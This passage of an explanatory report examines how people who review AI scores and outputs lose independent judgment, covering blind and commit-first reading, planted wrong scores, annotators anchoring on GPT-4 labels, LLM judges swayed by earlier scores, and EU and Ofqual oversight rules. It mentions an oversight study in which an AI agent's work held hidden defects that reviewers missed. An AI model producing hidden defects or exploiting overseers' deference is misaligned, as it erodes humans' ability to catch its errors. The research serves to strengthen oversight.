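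Corrections can also come after the wrong scores have been used. Arlington ISD submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in 2025, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. A quarter of its tests from grades 3 to 8 gained points, but the state published school ratings in August without the new scores. The ratings of 38 Arlington schools rose only in December, four months later, according to the Austin Chronicle.

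The person who rescores an essay after a complaint also has the same training and rubric, and may share any habit the engine learned from people. A former Texas grader told the Austin Chronicle that he feared the engine would undervalue unusual or flowery writing. If the people who supplied its training scores undervalued such writing too, a teacher could be right to complain and still get the same score.

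## Which review procedures keep human judgment independent?

Hiding the machine's score until raters have recorded their own is the only procedure that guarantees an independent first judgment. The other procedures are used either to detect when raters have lost their independence or to select which essays people read. Testing programmes have used most of them for years. But no programme appears to have published results from the most direct test of reviewers who see machine scores, which is to plant wrong scores and count how many the reviewers correct.

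### Hiding the machine's score throughout

A reading is fully blind only if the programme withholds the engine's score and anything that hints at it, such as the engine's comments or the reason it picked the essay. The Texas Education Agency says it hides the engine's score from raters to keep their scoring independent.

Blind reading prevents anchoring and deference, and keeps the engine's errors out of the scores used to retrain it. But it can't remove habits the engine learned from raters, or stop raters from learning to predict the engine's scores.

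The main drawback of hiding the machine's score from raters is that they must read every essay in full. At four minutes each, 10,000 essays take about 667 hours. Raters also can't use the machine's score to catch something they overlooked, although the programme can recover some of that benefit by combining the human and machine scores.

### Scoring first, then seeing the machine's score

A programme can hide the machine's score until the rater has scored the essay and that score is locked. The rater can then keep the first score or enter a revised one, and the system logs both. This protects the first score from anchoring while letting the rater correct an oversight. The programme can use the first scores to monitor raters and retrain the engine, even if it reports the revised ones.

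Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two review procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw an AI's predictions alongside each X-ray. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the predictions and could revise it.

The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took about as long as the other group, which surprised the researchers. They rarely changed their answers when the AI's differed, and they found its advice less useful.

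So the procedure kept the radiologists' judgment independent, but they left much of the AI's advice unused. The AI was more accurate than they were, so its advice could have helped them. Yet the group that saw its predictions from the start was only marginally more accurate, because those radiologists also followed its mistakes. For findings that threatened the animal's life, it made little difference when the radiologists saw the predictions.

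Another drawback of committing first was that these radiologists were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A scoring programme that uses this procedure should therefore send large disagreements to another reader automatically.

The experiment was small, and each radiologist used only one of the two procedures, so differences between the radiologists may have affected the results. The form also started with every finding marked absent, which was correct about 93% of the time. To revise an answer, a radiologist had to reopen a long form that was already mostly right, whereas an essay rater would only have to reconsider one or two numbers.

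Essay raters seem more willing to revise their scores. In the 2024 experiment, teachers scored essays blind and then saw a language model's scores. The experts' agreement with the reference scores rose, so they must have changed a fair number of their own.

### Does making people think first help?

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Other such features make people ask for the advice or wait for it to load. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that these features reduced overreliance on an AI significantly more than explaining its recommendations did.

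Participants disliked these forcing procedures, however, and tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others, so a programme can't assume that forced commitment will help the raters most inclined to accept whatever score they see.

Other early results were mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which predicting first improved accuracy only slightly, and an earlier experiment of their own that found no difference. Most of this work used members of the public, who may handle advice differently from professionals.

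*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display meant to make it easier for people to check the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The display spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Chen and colleagues also had disappointing results with written explanations, which led tutors to follow more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

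These results suggest that requiring reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine score protects their independence better than giving them better explanations of the score. But there is only weak evidence that recording a judgment first makes the final decision more accurate.

### A second blind reading of a random share

A programme can also pick essays at random and have a second person score them without seeing any earlier score. This addresses the main weakness of adjudication rules, which is that they ignore essays on which the rater and the machine agree.

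In the earlier example, a rater and a machine each scored 10% of 10,000 essays wrong. If the rater judged independently, 100 of the 8,200 scores they agreed on were wrong, or 1.2%. If the rater copied the machine on half the essays, 550 of the 9,100 scores they agreed on were wrong, or 6.0%. A second reader who made no mistakes and checked a tenth of the essays they agreed on would easily notice the difference.

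Second readers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 10% of essays, and make the same mistake as the others when all of them are wrong, they will dispute about 11% of the agreed scores in the first case and 15% in the second. With 800 to 900 essays checked in each case, that difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so the programme would probably notice it, but would be less sure of it than if second readers made no mistakes.

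English exam boards do something similar for long answers. They pair examiners at random and have both mark the same response blind (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016, *Marking consistency metrics*). Some boards then award the higher mark if the two are close enough. Others always use a senior examiner as the second marker and award that person's mark. Awarding the higher mark gives a small advantage to students whose work is sampled for double marking.

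Reading a 10% sample of 10,000 essays takes about 67 hours at four minutes per essay, on top of the original scoring. The 10% check in Massachusetts shows that, besides reading the sample, someone has to look for patterns in the disagreements and investigate the largest ones.

### Adjudicators who see neither earlier score

When two scores conflict, the programme can send a third person a copy of the essay without scores or comments. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) observes that team leaders who review an examiner's marks are more likely to agree with them. Blind adjudication prevents this influence and keeps the adjudicator from simply choosing a number between the first two scores.

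The adjudicator may still guess that the essay is disputed. To prevent this, the programme can mix in essays on which the earlier scores agreed. These extra readings can also serve as the random check. In the example with independent raters, 1,800 essays had conflicting scores. Adding a tenth of the other 8,200 would give adjudicators 2,620 essays, nearly a third of them undisputed.

Blind adjudication takes time because the adjudicator must read the essay without guidance, and an adjudicator working alone may miss something that an earlier reader noticed. The programme shouldn't discard the earlier scores after adjudication, since averaging all three is usually more accurate than relying on the third. People can exchange reasons after each has recorded a score, as they do when two blind readings are followed by a joint decision.

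### Sending people the essays the engine finds hardest

Having people review the essays on which the engine has low confidence, as Texas does, mainly addresses fading attention. People read fewer essays that the engine has obviously scored correctly and focus on those whose scores they are most likely to change.

The Texas results suggest that the engine's confidence helps predict whether its score will match the final human score. The engine matched that score on only 72.5% of low-confidence short answers, compared with 87.1% of randomly chosen ones. Two people matched each other on 78.9% of the low-confidence answers, more often than the engine matched the final score. In the random sample, the engine matched the final score more often than two people matched each other.

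But sending low-confidence answers to people reached only about a third of the disagreements between the engine and the human scorers. These answers made up 16.3% of all short answers, and the engine and the human scorers disagreed on 27.5% of them. That is about 4.5% of all short answers, compared with a total disagreement rate of 12.9%.

If a wrong score has a high confidence rating, routing by confidence won't send that response to a human reader, so the programme still needs people to check a random sample. In Texas, readers' judgment is independent because the engine's scores are hidden from them. Routing by confidence does not itself make anyone's judgment independent.

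### How seeded essays test raters

Seeding tests whether raters still apply the agreed standard. The programme adds an essay with an agreed score to a rater's queue without telling the rater that it is a test. This can detect drift, fading attention and loss of skill, as long as the rater can't recognise the seeded essay.

In England, senior examiners choose the seeds from real exam answers before marking begins. They agree on a "definitive mark" for each and decide how far an examiner may depart from it. In Ofqual's example, an eight-mark question has a tolerance of one mark, so if the definitive mark is 6, an examiner may give 5, 6 or 7. A one-mark question would probably have no tolerance.

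Curcin notes that some boards have one senior examiner set the definitive mark, while others use a panel, whose members may influence each other. Rhead and colleagues found no formal record of who had set the mark for each seed.

A definitive mark can also be wrong. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, studied 10,786 seeded scripts from 724 exam papers. At least five ordinary examiners had scored each script blind. Benton compared their average mark with the definitive mark to see which better predicted how the student did in other exams.

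The averages predicted students' other results slightly better. Outside science, maths and modern languages, their correlation with those results was 0.771, compared with 0.744 for the definitive marks. Averaging cancels many individual errors, so this doesn't show that any one ordinary examiner is better than a senior. But an examiner who fails a seed may occasionally be right, particularly in essay subjects. If most examiners independently agree on a different mark for a seed, the board should reconsider its own mark.

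According to Rhead and colleagues, seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work and appear at intervals the examiner can't predict. Programmes can use more. Pearson, a testing company, lets administrators of its scoring platform set the rate, and its example uses one response in five. At a 5% rate, an examiner who reads 1,000 essays reads about 50 seeds, which takes more than three hours at four minutes each. Senior examiners also need time to prepare the seeds.

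Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) shows that most English boards still use seeds in on-screen marking. An examiner whose mark on a seed is too far from the agreed mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before continuing. The board may also check and correct the examiner's earlier marking.

Programmes respond differently when an examiner fails a check. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, a stopped examiner discusses the problem with a senior colleague and marks further items before returning to live work. Tes, an education magazine, reports that boards may permanently bar an examiner from a question after too many failures and re-mark all the answers that examiner had marked for it. Pearson's platform can lock out a rater who fails or send them a calibration set.

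A programme shouldn't remove a rater over one bad result. If a rule requires raters to pass four of their last five seeds, someone who passes 90% of seeds in the long run would fail it 8% of the time, while someone who passes 70% would still meet it 53% of the time. A poor result on five seeds is a reason to talk to the rater, but five seeds are too few to judge them by.

Seeds lose their value if raters recognise them. Rhead and colleagues warn that an examiner may get feedback on a seed and then mark the same seed again later. Some examiners also help set the definitive marks for seeds that they later mark themselves. A board could also make its marking look better by dropping the seeds that examiners often fail, which may be the most informative ones.

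Ordinary seeds have a further limitation when raters can see machine scores. Raters will spot the seeds at once if they lack the machine scores that every live essay has. If the seeds carry correct machine scores, a rater can pass by copying them, so the programme has to attach wrong scores to some seeds.

### Planting wrong machine scores

To test how well reviewers check machine scores, the programme attaches a wrong machine score to an essay with an agreed score and puts the essay in a reviewer's queue. If the agreed score is 3, the reviewer might see a 5. The programme records whether the reviewer changes the score and how close the new score is to 3. It must use essays whose official results are already settled, or replace the planted score automatically, so that no student's result suffers.

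There seems to be no published case of a testing programme routinely planting wrong scores to check its reviewers. Programmes like the one in Texas have less reason to, because their raters don't see the engine's scores. The need is greater where lecturers approve a chatbot's marks, but universities rarely have anything like an exam board's seeding system. The Greek experiment by Goulas and colleagues planted one wrong mark per teacher, which is a useful model, but it was done in a survey and not as a routine check.

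Testing people with cases whose answers are already known is well established in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two American examples. Airport security systems add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

The airport method of planting threat images is the closest working model. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested how well it measures performance. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. Planted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was planted.

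Screeners' results on planted images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This matters because screeners in an earlier study at another airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. A scoring programme could run a similar check by having experts blindly re-read ordinary essays that reviewers had approved, then seeing whether reviewers who caught more planted errors had also missed fewer real ones.

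Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% on average. If nearly everyone catches nearly everything, good and weak screeners get similar scores. By their formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. They recommend at least 0.8 when the results have consequences for individuals.

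Choosing suitable wrong scores to test essay reviewers is harder than choosing a picture of a gun to test baggage screeners. Morin, Black and colleagues (2018), in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, asked examiners to discuss answers that had received widely different marks. For most of the English answers, they traced the disagreement to a mark scheme that wasn't precise enough to settle it. Such an answer can have more than one legitimate mark, so a reviewer who leaves the machine's score unchanged may not have made a mistake.

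Wrong scores planted to test reviewers should resemble the machine's real mistakes. For models that bunch marks in the middle, that means giving outstanding essays decent marks and weak essays passable ones. Reviewers would catch very large errors, such as a zero on an excellent essay, even if they were missing subtler ones. Essays that blind readers score consistently are probably easier to review than ordinary essays, so planting errors only on those could make reviewers look more careful than they are.

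Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports similar advice from a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The researchers recommend observing people when the machine's performance is good, mediocre and poor. Testing a scoring programme's reviewers only with absurd scores would show little about how they handle plausible ones.

The timing of planted errors may matter too. In *Bias in the Loop*, researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. They made the first three tables either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions changed how people checked the rest. Planting several errors on a reviewer's first morning could make that reviewer unusually suspicious, so programmes should spread them out.

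Planting errors may improve reviewing as well as measure it, because reviewers see errors more often and have a reason to look for them. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. Someone also has to collect the results, and in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that some airports hadn't been sending their data on planted threats to the national database, although policy required it.

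### How many planted errors does a programme need?

Suppose a programme wants reviewers to catch 90% of planted errors and needs to identify anyone who catches only 70%. If a reviewer misses each error with probability q, the chance of missing at least k out of n is

P = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of n. The programme picks k so that no more than 5% of good reviewers (q = 0.1) fail, then calculates how many weak reviewers (q = 0.3) would fail.

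| Planted errors | Misses needed to fail | Good reviewers who fail | Weak reviewers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 76% |
| 25 | 6 | 3% | 81% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 94% |

Twenty-five planted errors are enough to identify about four in five weak reviewers. If 3% of essays carry planted errors, roughly the rate at the airport, a reviewer will meet 25 of them in about 830 essays, which take 55 hours to review at four minutes each. A lecturer who marks 150 essays a year would need more than five years.

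Comparing detection rates between two groups, such as this year's reviews and last year's, takes more planted errors because chance affects both results. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level, a programme needs about 62 planted errors in each group.

Those 62 errors can be spread over many reviewers, so a university department could run the test even if no lecturer marks enough essays alone. But results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, so the test then needs more errors. With ten reviewers per group and a correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's results, it needs about 147 errors per group, or about 15 per reviewer.

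### Measures of lost independence

The detection rate for planted errors measures how often reviewers correct the machine, but not why they fail to. A reviewer who approves a wrong 5 may have deferred to the machine, or may have given the essay a 5 without seeing its score. To tell which, the programme needs similar raters to score the same essays blind, without seeing the machine's scores. If 15% of blind raters also give a 5 and 30% of reviewers approve it, only about half of the failures come from seeing the score.

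A better design tests independence directly by showing reviewers the same essay with one of two planted scores. If the planted scores are two points apart and reviewers' final scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, about 70 readings with each score would estimate the anchoring weight to within 0.1. Nobody needs to know the essay's true score, but the programme must show some reviewers scores it knows are wrong.

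It is easier to compare how closely raters agree with the machine with and without seeing its score, because this requires no planted errors. The anchoring weights for British examiners came from this comparison. Each rater scores some essays blind and others with the machine's score in view, and a second group scores the same essays with the conditions swapped.

That gap measures how far people change their judgments, but not whether they should. Instructions can also affect it. Morin and colleagues had examiners mark 50 fresh scripts and review 50 already marked ones, and swapped the two sets between examiners. This is the right basic design, but reviewers were supposed to change a mark only if it was wrong, so any closer agreement when reviewing would partly reflect that rule.

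If raters score an essay before seeing the machine's score, the programme can count how often they change their minds and in which direction. A low rate of change may mean that raters have good reasons for disagreeing with the machine, or that they just dislike revising, as the radiologists in Fogliato's study seemed to. A high rate may mean that they are using the advice sensibly, or that they score carelessly at first because they expect the machine to correct them. Including essays with agreed scores lets the programme check whether the changes bring raters closer to those scores.

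The log also can't show that a rater has learned to predict the machine, because that rater's first score would already match the machine's and need no change. The programme should therefore track whether first scores move towards the machine's over several months, and use old essays to check whether the rater's standard has changed.

Reading time is the easiest measure to collect and one of the weakest. Someone who approves a 600-word essay in ten seconds almost certainly didn't read it, but a normal reading time doesn't show independence. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners worked at the same speed whether or not they could see earlier marks, yet seeing those marks considerably changed the marks they gave. Shorter times can also be harmless. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display helped people find errors faster without making them less accurate.

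Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't keep their judgment independent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was correct, failed visibly, or contained a hidden defect. The researchers recorded what people did, where they looked, and how confident they felt.

People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A reviewer can therefore spend time on the work, look in the right place and feel confident, but still approve an error.

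## Do these findings apply to people who check other AI outputs?

People who check other kinds of AI output also tend to shift their answers towards the AI's when they can see it, but some professionals give the AI's answer too little weight. The essay research is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. Its remedies are also harder to use elsewhere, because few fields have an agreed rubric, regularly tested raters and second readings that take only a few minutes.

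### How similar are the jobs?

One comparable job is rating the answers language models write. AI companies use these ratings to compare models and train them to give more of the answers people prefer. Another comparable job is approving an AI's label or diagnosis, as a doctor does when software suggests that a patient has an infection.

In both jobs, people work through many similar cases and may see the machine's verdict before they decide. If the machine is good, serious errors are rare. Staff also have a reason to go along with the machine if their manager judges them by how often they agree with it. Several earlier results should therefore carry over. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and reviewing only disagreements misses the errors that people have accepted, whatever the task.

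The table shows some typical differences.

| | Scoring essays | Rating a model's answers | Approving a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Settled rubric | Guidelines that people may read differently | Medical criteria, sometimes a later test |
| People | Trained raters | Often online workers with brief instructions | Professionals with years of training |
| Second opinion | A few minutes | Minutes to hours | Expensive specialist time |
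| Can the person judge the work fully? | Usually | Not if it is long or technical | Not if the AI uses records the doctor hasn't read |

The last difference matters most. Suppose a person's errors are three times as large as the machine's and unrelated to them. The most accurate blend, by the formula for combining two scores, would give the machine 90% of the weight. A blind judgment would still be independent, but it would add little accuracy, and most disagreements would come from the person's mistakes.

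Errors that a human and an AI share are easier to find in medicine than in essay scoring, because the correct diagnosis sometimes becomes known. A laboratory can confirm a urinary infection within two to four days, and a clinic can then compare its decisions with the results. A scoring programme has to assemble a panel of experts to find shared errors.

### Annotators who saw a model's labels

The closest parallel to the British marking studies is a study of text annotation, in which people label pieces of writing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. The main part of the study used 200 quotes from New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated.

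Five people labelled each quote without help. In three other conditions, five different people also saw GPT-4's labels. These labels appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
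| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three ways of showing the suggestions, so saying they came from AI made little difference to how often a majority adopted them.

Having five annotators didn't protect the result, because all five saw the same suggestion. Majority voting cancels out errors people make independently, but it amplifies a bias they share. If each annotator has a 45% chance of choosing a certain label, a majority of five will choose it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it 84% of the time.

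The annotators seem to have kept reading the quotes. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. With the suggestions, they did no worse on simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, and they felt more confident in their answers.

The suggestions made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels that people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same both times. Sighted monitoring made British examiners look better in the same way.

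Reviewing GPT-4's labels could also change a study's conclusions. Annotators who saw its suggestions found 19 quotes in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, while unaided annotators found four.

The annotators in the experiment became less independent but not necessarily less accurate. The task had no settled answers, and unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, so some suggested labels may have been ones that people had overlooked. Experts might also have resisted the suggestions more than online workers did.

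### Helping people check facts

AI companies have a direct interest in this problem because they want to use AI to help people judge the work of more capable AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who get a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

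In *Human-AI Complementarity*, another Google DeepMind team (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. Careful human raters had already decided whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, collected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without help.

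The AI also reported how confident it was. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people these sentences and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain is small because people handled only 15% of the sentences.

The researchers then gave separate groups nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences and compared each group with an unaided one. Showing only search results and selected evidence worked best. When the AI's verdict, which people didn't see, was right, this help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

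Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict could copy the verdict instead of checking the evidence. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and overall they were no more accurate.

In a follow-up with more ratings of each sentence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI's confident verdicts were combined with the majority votes of people who saw only the evidence.

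This suggests that a scoring engine could help raters by highlighting passages to check while keeping its score hidden. A scoring programme would need to test this, because the choice of passages might still influence the rater, and chemistry facts or dates are easier to check against a quotation than the quality of an argument is.

The benefit didn't last in Google DeepMind's study. In a later round with workers from the same pool, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Practice may not explain the whole improvement, because some of the weaker raters may have left the pool. A company that tested its assistant only once could keep using it after it had started to make people less accurate.

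### Doctors who gave an AI too little weight

People don't always defer when shown an AI's verdict. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of six imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary infection. The doctors estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again.

The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive a result either from an AI tool that used the patient's records or from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they knew well. They told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones, so the two results were equally informative.

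Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far the doctors should have moved:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often infected and uninfected patients get a given result. It is 0.8/0.4, or 2, for a positive result and 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, for a negative one, so a negative result is more informative.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight the doctors gave to each result. The table applies those weights to a patient whose chance of infection was 50% beforehand.

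| Result | Bayes' rule | Doctors who saw the dipstick | Doctors who saw the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly but gave a negative AI result only about half the weight it deserved. Overall, their estimates moved by about 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and 11 after an AI result. Responses varied between doctors, and about a third of those who saw the AI's results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick's.

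This affected treatment too. Doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The Greek teachers deferred slightly more to a mark when they thought it came from an AI, so the two experiments had opposite results. But the teachers' experiment compared an AI with a colleague, while the doctors' experiment compared an AI with a test they had learned to interpret. Doctors learn in training that this type of dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. The doctors in the experiment had no such rule for the AI, though they knew its error rates.

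The doctors who ignored the AI were more likely than the others to mention distrust or a lack of transparency. They also tended to work in clinics that used less technology, though they weren't noticeably less familiar with generative AI.

Doctors who do use an AI can make a different mistake. In the second part of the experiment, everyone saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told half the doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result. In one version, two positive results should raise a 50% chance of infection to 74% if they are independent, but only to 67% if the AI has already used the dipstick result.

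The doctors changed their estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the results overlapped. Under Bayes' rule, they would have changed them by 7.3 percentage points less when the results overlapped. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave an AI too little weight and double-counted evidence. Telling people that two signals overlap is evidently not enough to make them adjust for the overlap.

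The patients and the AI tool were imaginary, and the experiment shows only how doctors reacted to an unfamiliar tool. They might trust a tool more after using it for a year, which may be why the radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI's findings. The tool's results were also random, so the experiment can't show how often doctors would follow a wrong diagnosis.

These doctors show why a programme that plants errors to test its reviewers should also check what they do when the AI is right. Someone who ignores the AI will never follow a planted error, and will look like an excellent reviewer if that is the only test.

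### Can a second AI replace the human reviewer?

A second AI's judgment isn't necessarily independent, because the earlier score may influence it too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were fairly good and stayed the same throughout. Sometimes the models saw only the text and the rubric. Other times they were also told that the text was a revision, how many attempts there had been, and what the earlier score was. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark.

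Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this history. The average fall was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for two of the three Llama models. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's scores for one summary. Its average score was 4.25 without the history and 3.82 with a history of earlier scores that averaged about 2.5. The average therefore moved roughly a quarter of the way toward the earlier scores. British examiners who saw a colleague's mark moved about two thirds of the way toward it, but the comparison is weak because the GPT-4.1 result covers only one model and one text.

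The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to disregard the history. Its scores for the summary then no longer depended on whether the earlier score was high or low, but they still fell by 0.46 points when any history was present, apparently because the history indicated that an earlier version had failed. Human adjudicators who receive only disputed essays may have a similar problem. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step made the fall larger, at 0.63 points.

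Seeing an earlier verdict also made GPT-4.1 worse at catching real mistakes. The researchers gave it 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified as following or breaking the rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it couldn't see the wrong label and only 25 when it could. In another set, it classified 167 messages correctly on its own, but it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when the researchers added one. A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented the average loss of accuracy in this second set, but it hadn't prevented the fall in scores for the summary.

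It is easier to keep a model's judgment independent than a person's. A developer can leave the earlier score out of the prompt, and a model that starts each task afresh has no memory of it. The developer can also run the same model on the same text with and without the earlier score to test directly whether the score affects its judgment.

But hiding the first model's score from the second doesn't remove errors that both make for other reasons. In the annotation study, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 score of 0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people (0.47). The three models in the British marking study also often erred in the same direction. A second model may therefore confirm the first one's mistake even if it hasn't seen the first one's answer.

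### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, so the requirement should cover most software that marks students' work for schools and universities.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that companies providing high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

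Being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it. The raters in Google DeepMind's study saw several warnings that the AI's information could be misleading, yet some forms of help still led them to follow its wrong verdicts. Article 14 doesn't require people to record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, or require anyone to measure how often they catch its errors.

The article comes closest to requiring independence in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. But both people are checking a match that the machine has already made, so it may influence their judgment even if they work separately.

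These duties don't apply yet. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists education among the areas where the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems in use by the new date unless their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include many used by state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

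Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective could still come to mean more than having a person present. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the article and could use them to ask for evidence that reviewers correct a system's errors, although the law doesn't oblige it to.

### What England's exam regulator requires

England's rules are stricter about who does the marking. Ofqual (2024) set out its position in a policy paper that it updated in July 2026. An announcement of the update, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

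Under that approach, an exam board can't use AI as the only marker of a student's work. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) adds that using AI as the primary marker wouldn't comply either, because the rules require human judgment in marking decisions. That appears to rule out the Texas arrangement, in which people never see most of the answers.

Ofqual's definition of an assessor also mentions judgment. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes it as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which involves using set criteria to judge what a student has achieved. Someone who approves marks without reading the work would probably not meet that definition.

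But the definition doesn't require the person to judge the work before seeing another mark. English exam boards have long let senior examiners see the marks they are reviewing, so "review" doesn't imply a blind reading. An examiner who reads an essay carefully but then moves their own mark two thirds of the way to the AI's could still say they had used their judgment.

If AI ever became the primary marker, Williamson writes, people could second-mark every answer, second-mark a sample, or only monitor the statistics. Second-marking every answer could cancel the savings that make AI attractive, but if people only monitored the statistics, nobody would read most of the work. Williamson writes that how much human involvement is enough "remains a key regulatory question", and lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of using people less.

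Ofqual is more enthusiastic about using AI to check the quality of human marking. An exam board could do this while keeping its examiners fully independent, as the GRE did when it compared each rater's score with a hidden machine score. It could also show examiners the AI's mark before they decide, and they would still award the marks.
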